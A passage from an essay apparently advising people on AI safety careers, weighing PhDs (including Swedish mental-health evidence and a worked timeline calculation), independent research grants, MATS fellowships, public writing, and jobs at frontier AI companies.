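Academics also have less computing power and little or no access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. When a reader asked how much this mattered, the author called it a "medium-sized deal". Academics can often demonstrate an idea on a small model, but then someone with a larger budget has to scale it up. The author had regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* notes that training one large vision-language model costs more than most academic labs spend on research in a year. It recommends academia for work such as theory, benchmark design and probing models' alignment. For many students, then, the constraint affects their choice of topic more than whether they should do a PhD.

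The author directly contradicts Gleave on feedback. The author says that projects last months or years, and that students often work alone and may see their supervisor once a week at most. The supervisor may also not be an expert on the topic. But Gleave is describing a mentor's feedback on an idea, while the author is mostly describing the wait to find out whether a finished project succeeded. Gleave's argument holds even with weekly meetings, provided the supervisor knows the area. Both say the quality of the mentor matters enormously.

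The author's other complaints are that PhDs harm mental health and lock people in for three to seven years.

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* also gives several arguments for doing one. The author agrees that freedom to try ideas and watch them fail builds research taste. A PhD may be the best option for people who can't get a job at a safety organisation, or who need several years of stable employment for a visa. It can also add a safety researcher to the field, because the PhD place might otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation would have filled the job with another safety researcher anyway.

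One commenter replied that people who want to do research should do a PhD if they can get one, because it is the easiest source of research funding for anyone without a doctorate. Students can attend fellowships and training programmes while receiving a stipend. This argument is strong for someone who would otherwise apply for one short grant after another, but weak for someone with a good job offer.

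### The evidence on mental health

Surveys suggest that depression is common among PhD students. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky et al., 2021) estimates that 24% have clinically significant symptoms. In *How is your thesis going?* (Friedrich, Bareis et al., 2023), a third of the 589 students surveyed at one German university scored above the cut-off for depression. These surveys rely on self-reports and can't show whether the PhD caused the symptoms.

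Swedish medical records provide a better test. *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer et al., 2024) found that 6.7% of Swedish PhD students had a diagnosis or treatment for depression in a given year, against 5.6% of people with a master's degree who had not gone on to a PhD. Medical records miss people who never seek help, but adjusting for the difference in methods raised the estimate only to about 10%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the PhD, but a gap opened after it began and reached 2.4 percentage points by the fifth year.

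*The impact of PhD studies on mental health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2025) looks at prescriptions for psychiatric medication. Before starting, future PhD students used such medication about as much as similar people with master's degrees. By the fifth year, their use was 40% above pre-PhD levels, and it fell notably after that, when most students graduate. The increase appeared in every broad field except medicine and health. In Bergvall and colleagues' 2024 working paper, which covers 20,085 students, about 7% used such medication in the year before they started, so a 40% rise is roughly three percentage points.

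The claim that PhDs harm mental health on average therefore holds up for Sweden, though the effect is much smaller than surveys imply. The two Swedish studies share some data, so they don't independently confirm each other. Swedish students are also university employees with strong labour rights, and conditions elsewhere may be worse. But *A Longitudinal Study of Mental Wellbeing in Students in Aotearoa New Zealand* found that wellbeing fell only slightly when students started a PhD, and the true change could easily be zero. None of these studies compares a PhD with a job in AI safety. Gleave's impression is that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may fare as badly as PhD students.

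### Lawsen on timelines

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, warns against treating a median forecast as the date when AGI will arrive. At the time, the median forecast for a question on the forecasting site Metaculus was July 2027, but forecasters gave only a 7% chance to 2027. They gave 41% to dates after January 2029, then six years away, and 9% to the question's criteria having already been met.

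Lawsen then supposed that all work becomes worthless once AGI arrives. Dividing 41% by the remaining 91% gives 45%, so a career delayed by six years would keep about 45% of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person slightly more than twice as effective. He added that such forecasts are unreliable, which should spread the probabilities out further. He expected personal fit to matter much more.

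Lawsen's calculation understates what a person loses by delaying, because it uses the chance that AGI arrives after the delay ends and leaves out the six years of work lost even if AGI comes much later. But it also overstates the loss by treating a PhD as pure delay, which Lawsen himself calls badly wrong. PhD students do research, and he cites a paper that Collin Burns wrote in the second year of a PhD. In *Should you do a PhD?*, Linsefors (2020) also describes a PhD as an entry-level research job, and says people should only do one if they want that job for its own sake.

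### A worked example

This example, with invented probabilities, illustrates the argument. Suppose a PhD takes five years, produces nothing useful in that time, and triples the value of each later year's work. The tripling comes from a commenter on Gleave's post, who thought it plausible because a few researchers produce much of the value of research. Suppose also that AGI arrives in either 3 or 15 years, and that work stops mattering then.

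Let *p* be the probability of the 15-year case. Someone who starts work now gets 3 years of work in the short case and 15 in the long one, for an expected value of 3(1 − *p*) + 15*p*, or 3 + 12*p*. The PhD student gets nothing in the short case and ten years at triple value in the long one, for an expected value of 30*p*. The PhD has the higher expected value if 30*p* is greater than 3 + 12*p*, which means *p* is above one sixth, or about 17%. At that threshold, the average wait for AGI is five years, the length of the PhD, so someone who planned around the average would wrongly conclude that the PhD was worthless.

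If the date were known to be *T* years away, work after a five-year PhD would have to be *T*/(*T* − 5) times as good as work without one to make up for the lost time. That is 1.5 times for 15 years, 2 times for 10 years and 6 times for 6 years. With five years or less, no improvement would be enough.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of the 15-year case needed for the PhD to win |
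|---|---|
| None | Above 17% |
| Work during the PhD is worth half as much as ordinary work | Above 8% |
| The PhD only doubles the value of later work | Above 38% |
| The PhD raises the value of later work by half | The PhD never wins |
| A year's work now is worth 3 times a year's work in ten years | Above 45% |
| A year's work now is worth 10 times a year's work in ten years | The PhD never wins |

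The size of the improvement is the weakest assumption, because nobody has measured it. It should also be compared with what the same person would have learned in five years of work, so tripling looks optimistic for anyone with a good job offer.

The last two rows reflect an objection to Lawsen's post. A commenter argued that early work is more valuable because the field is growing quickly and some research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year can't do what ten people could do in ten years. For community building, the commenter estimated that a year of labour now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year of labour a decade from now.

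Lawsen agreed that this mattered but raised two opposing considerations: people working just before AGI will know much more about what it looks like, and research leads may become more valuable as the field fills with junior people who need direction. In the late-2025 MATS interviews, employers said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, which supports the second point.

Lawsen is right that a short median timeline is not enough to rule out a PhD. His title goes too far, though, because timelines do decide the choice in the unmodified example, where someone who gives the 15-year case a 10% chance should start work and someone who gives it a 30% chance should do the PhD.

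### Advice since 2024

Advisers have become somewhat less favourable to PhDs. In July 2025, in the Forum question-and-answer thread *AMA: Ask Career Advisors Anything*, an adviser told a mathematics graduate in Germany that an older article on PhDs from the adviser's organisation mostly held up, but that the adviser would now lean further away from doing one. The main reason was that AI might advance soon, so in many scenarios doing good now would be better than spending years building skills. The adviser also thought few impact-focused jobs strictly required a PhD, apart from professorships, posts titled "research scientist" and perhaps some policy jobs. The adviser had dropped out of a PhD and admitted to possible bias.

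Others still recommend keeping the option open. In *You should consider applying to PhDs soon* (late 2024), Bilal Chughtai encouraged junior safety researchers to apply if they had no immediate career plans, because applying takes fairly little effort and an offer gives them another choice. Many deadlines fall in mid-December. Someone who applies in December 2026 would normally start in autumn 2027 and, on a five-year programme, finish in 2032.

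They would not have to stay that long. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* reports from personal experience that planning from the outset to review the choice later made it easier to leave. Lawsen points out that it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one, so a student can change course if AGI starts to look closer. This makes starting a PhD less risky than the five-year example suggests, but only if the warning comes early enough for the student to do something useful after leaving.

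## Independent research, fellowships and jobs at AI companies

People who skip a PhD, or leave one early, can also do research without an employer. John Wentworth, then 29, argued for this in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He set his own research agenda, published most of his work on LessWrong and expected to earn about $90,000 that year from grants. Each grant application took him about a day to write, and he typically received a decision in about a month.

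### Wentworth's case for working alone

Wentworth argues that alignment suits independent researchers because nobody yet knows how to frame the problem. He compares the field to optics before Newton, when, according to Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. If the existing ways of thinking are inadequate, the field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers. Those people have to spend a lot of time explaining themselves because they can't assume readers share their starting point.

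Wentworth tells newcomers to read enough to know what others have tried and why it failed. They should then answer what the most important problems in their field are and how they are going to solve them, two questions he adapts from ones Richard Hamming used to ask chemists at Bell Labs. He thinks the most common mistake among newcomers is not knowing what is holding the field back or how their work would help.

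He also advises people to use knowledge that others in the field lack, as he did with systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory. Someone whose only tools are programming and some machine learning should not be surprised if others have already had their idea.

The next step is to publish the reasoning behind the plan, with plenty of examples, and to ask experienced researchers directly for comments, since they ignore most posts. Wentworth summarises how Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, thought about applicants. Successful ones usually had a trusted referee, public writing that showed they understood the problem, or, rarely, an application that showed this understanding by itself. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on public writing, and guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers to Hamming's questions got funded.

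He wrote for people with roughly graduate-level technical knowledge, with or without the degree. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later.

### Grants to individuals now

The Long-Term Future Fund, which Wentworth considered the best funder for this work, closed in 2026. According to EA Funds, the grant-making programme that housed it, the fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or an average of a little over $40,000 per grant.

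Applicants were already having a harder time before it closed. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its future income and put on hold about 40% of the grants that met its standard. One applicant reported sending two emails over four months and getting no reply.

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, explains that its managers had other work they considered more valuable. Some of the grants he most wanted to make, including grants to individuals, also created legal complications for the fund's parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he had found himself limiting which grants he would consider.

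Individuals can still apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the old fund and expects most grants to be below $150,000. It began with about $1 million, enough for roughly two dozen grants of the old fund's average size, and was trying to raise more. Its team prioritises founders because it thinks the field has many ways to develop people but too few ways to start organisations. At launch, the team did not promise a response time. Individuals can also apply to Lightcone Commons, a funding platform Habryka started. It expected to give away $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to hold further rounds about every three months.

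Wentworth's figures therefore describe 2021. Total funding may be higher now, but someone who wants a salary to pursue their own ideas has to compete with people starting organisations, and can't count on an answer within a month.

### Learning without a mentor

Gleave and colleagues, who recommend a PhD for future research leads, object that independent researchers usually work alone and without a mentor. Gleave thinks people who believe isolation doesn't affect them are probably fooling themselves. Researchers without a mentor also have to develop each idea far enough to see for themselves whether it works. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are unlikely to be enough.

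In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith gives a similar ranking for conceptual research, though he calls it a guess. He puts working under a strong conceptual researcher above most PhDs, and a good PhD above independent work. He also warns that few conceptual researchers have time to mentor anyone.

Gleave concedes that lacking a mentor may do little harm in areas such as interpretability, where experiments quickly show whether an idea works. Coding agents should make this true of more topics by making experiments faster to build. But a quick result only shows whether a method worked, and a newcomer may still need help judging whether the question mattered.

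Wentworth's kind of research benefits least from the exception, because it involves few experiments. His argument does give a reason to trust mentors less in that area, because if senior researchers are thinking about the problem in the wrong way, they may also misjudge new ideas. But a beginner can't easily tell whether experts were right to dismiss an idea, so working alone on theory makes most sense for people who already have research experience. Gleave suggests that anyone considering it should ask whether they have a track record, whether they have done well with little supervision, and who will give them feedback.

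### Möhn's four years

Richard Möhn's *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) describes a failed attempt at a career in the field. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and had a bachelor's degree in computer science. From 2016 he ran reinforcement-learning experiments as a research student, then worked part-time while writing code that he hoped would persuade alignment organisations to hire him. One of them, Ought, turned him down.

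Paul Christiano then funded Möhn for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he had to pay his social insurance. When the money ran out, the Long-Term Future Fund and another fund rejected his applications, months after Wentworth got his first grant. Möhn also won a place at a research camp in Toronto, where the organisers chose his proposal for one of the teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself during the camp.

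He did not blame the funders. He thought his results had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and that he had not built relationships with people who could vouch for him. He had missed the best chances to travel and meet researchers, and for family reasons he didn't want to move. He also knew less maths and machine learning than most young researchers in the field.

Möhn later changed his mind about his biggest mistake. Two weeks after the post, he wrote that he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying the basics of machine learning. By December he thought doing projects might have been fine if he had stayed in one area. He suggested that programming-language theory, which already interested him, might have been a better choice than machine learning, which seemed most relevant to alignment.

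That last suggestion is close to Wentworth's advice to use knowledge others lack, but there is no way to know whether it would have worked. One success and one failure are also too few to estimate the odds. Möhn's account is still a useful corrective, because Wentworth had already succeeded when he wrote and was encouraging others to follow. The account also shows how fragile this way of working is when one person provides all the money.

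Möhn soon returned, apparently in a support role. By October 2020 he was coordinating applications for a later camp, and his LessWrong profile, shown with *I'm leaving AI alignment*, now refers to projects that "we're sponsoring" at an organisation called Ashgro.

### Fellowships

A fellowship provides much of what Möhn lacked, including a mentor and regular contact with other researchers. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, with extensions of six months or more offered to some fellows. With that many mentors, most fellows should get well over Gleave's minimum. The summer 2027 programme lasts almost 12 weeks and offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 worth of computing, and free housing. Applications open on 17 December 2026.

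Getting into MATS has become much harder. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* later reported that applications had grown roughly 20-fold in three years. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers, a rate of 5.7%. The nearest comparable figure for summer 2025 is about 7%. Applications have not grown steadily. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives between 878 and 1,454 completed applications for each of the four rounds before summer 2026.

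A rejection is weak evidence that someone would be a poor researcher. Across five rounds of selection, MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the round. A standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them. Mentors rated only the applicants who were admitted, so these results understate how well the process separates strong applicants from weak ones. But luck probably matters a lot among applicants who come close.

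Reapplying is therefore reasonable, and MATS encourages it. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and they did better than first-time applicants, perhaps partly because people who nearly got in are more likely to try again. Some programmes are less selective, such as SPAR, which is remote, part-time and pays no stipend. It took about 300 people in one recent round.

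MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That is encouraging for people deciding whether to accept an offer, but it doesn't show how much the fellowship helped, because MATS chooses people who already look likely to succeed and some of them would have found jobs in the field anyway.

Another problem with alumni surveys is that successful people are more likely to answer. In early to mid-2024, MATS got replies from 72 people, 46% of the alumni of its first four programmes. A survey in late 2025 had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged and successful alumni. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Much of the benefit they reported came from becoming better known to employers.

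A fairer test would compare the weakest applicants MATS accepted in summer 2026 with those on its 63-person waiting list who never got a place. The two groups should be quite similar, so a large difference in their later careers would be decent evidence that the fellowship had an effect.

Fellowships are also less suited to the independent thinking Wentworth wanted. One MATS mentor wrote on LessWrong that even when mentors want fellows to spend time thinking, fellows' careers benefit most from projects they can show to others. The mentor had begun choosing people who would be happy to think without feeling much pressure to produce anything.

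### Whether to write publicly

Newcomers outside research often receive the same advice to publish that Wentworth gives. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, describes her attempt to enter the field in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*. Over about six months, she redesigned web pages for two AI safety organisations as a volunteer, took courses, spoke to career advisers and attended a conference in London, while treating her paid work "like a side project". By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract. Advisers had repeatedly told her to write publicly, but she doubted it was a good use of most people's time.

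Ben West, who was trying to hire people like her, agreed. He thought that applicants should instead show they can do the job they want, and that for most jobs an article is not the way to do this. He made a partial exception for jobs such as recruiting, where people have few other ways to show their skill.

Both pieces of advice can be right for different jobs. A theorist's work is writing, so funders can judge it once it is published, while a web designer can show an employer a website. Writing can also help strangers get noticed in a field where people often hire through acquaintances. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently hired for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. One commenter pointed out to Marais that unpaid work and public writing both favour people who can afford to wait for a job.

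### Jobs at AI companies

Many of the best-resourced alignment jobs are at the companies building the most capable AI systems. Rogers-Smith worried that people who set out to build skills might never switch to useful alignment work, but he thought working at Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood Research or OpenAI seemed like "a safe bet".

A commenter accepted this for Redwood, a nonprofit, but objected to the other three because they were leading the effort to make AI more capable. The commenter asked whether Rogers-Smith meant only their safety teams, and thought the ambiguity mattered because people were sending the guide to anyone who asked for career advice. The objection is sound, because someone who joins such a company to work on its products may speed up the development they are worried about.

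80,000 Hours has become more cautious about jobs at AI companies. In 2023, its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* described "many roles" as having high potential to reduce risks. The current version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), says "some roles" and gives its overall recommendation as "it's complicated". Koehler (2024) explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned. Several senior safety staff had left OpenAI, reportedly because the company had not given their team the computing power it had publicly promised.

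The main reason to join an AI company is to work directly on safety or security with better models, more computing power and stronger collaborators than are available outside. 80,000 Hours also thinks these companies are among the best places to learn about AI, and that a responsible one could influence its competitors. As an example, it cites the safety policy Anthropic published in 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones.

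The main reason not to join an AI company is that most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous systems, leaving less time to make them safe. 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding most research, product, marketing, sales and operations jobs at these companies unless the applicant has great confidence in the leadership. Even alignment work can speed up development. Training models on human feedback made them easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably accelerated the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall.

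80,000 Hours rejects the argument that taking a harmful job makes no difference because someone else would take it. It says that a company usually offers the job to the person it expects to do it best, so turning it down probably means the work gets done less well.

Other evidence weakens the case for joining even a safety team. Transformer reports that some company employees say they have little more access to models than academics do. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. High pay can also make it hard to leave, and colleagues may gradually change a person's views about the risks.

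*Several promising software engineers have asked me* goes further and opposes joining any of these companies, even as a safety researcher. The author argues that none of them has a workable plan for aligning smarter-than-human AI, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds much. Researchers who discover something important may also be unable to share it outside the company.

The disagreement with 80,000 Hours is largely about whether safety staff can still make a difference. Access to the companies' models is valuable if their methods can be improved, but doesn't help if the whole approach is hopeless. Nobody can settle this yet, but the "safe bet" claim is wrong either way, because it treats every job at a company as equally good.

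Someone considering a safety job at one of these companies should find out what the team will let them publish and whether the company could move them to other work. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to apply for different roles. It advises those who accept a job to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit. It also points to government institutes and nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, where people can use many of the same skills with less risk of doing harm.
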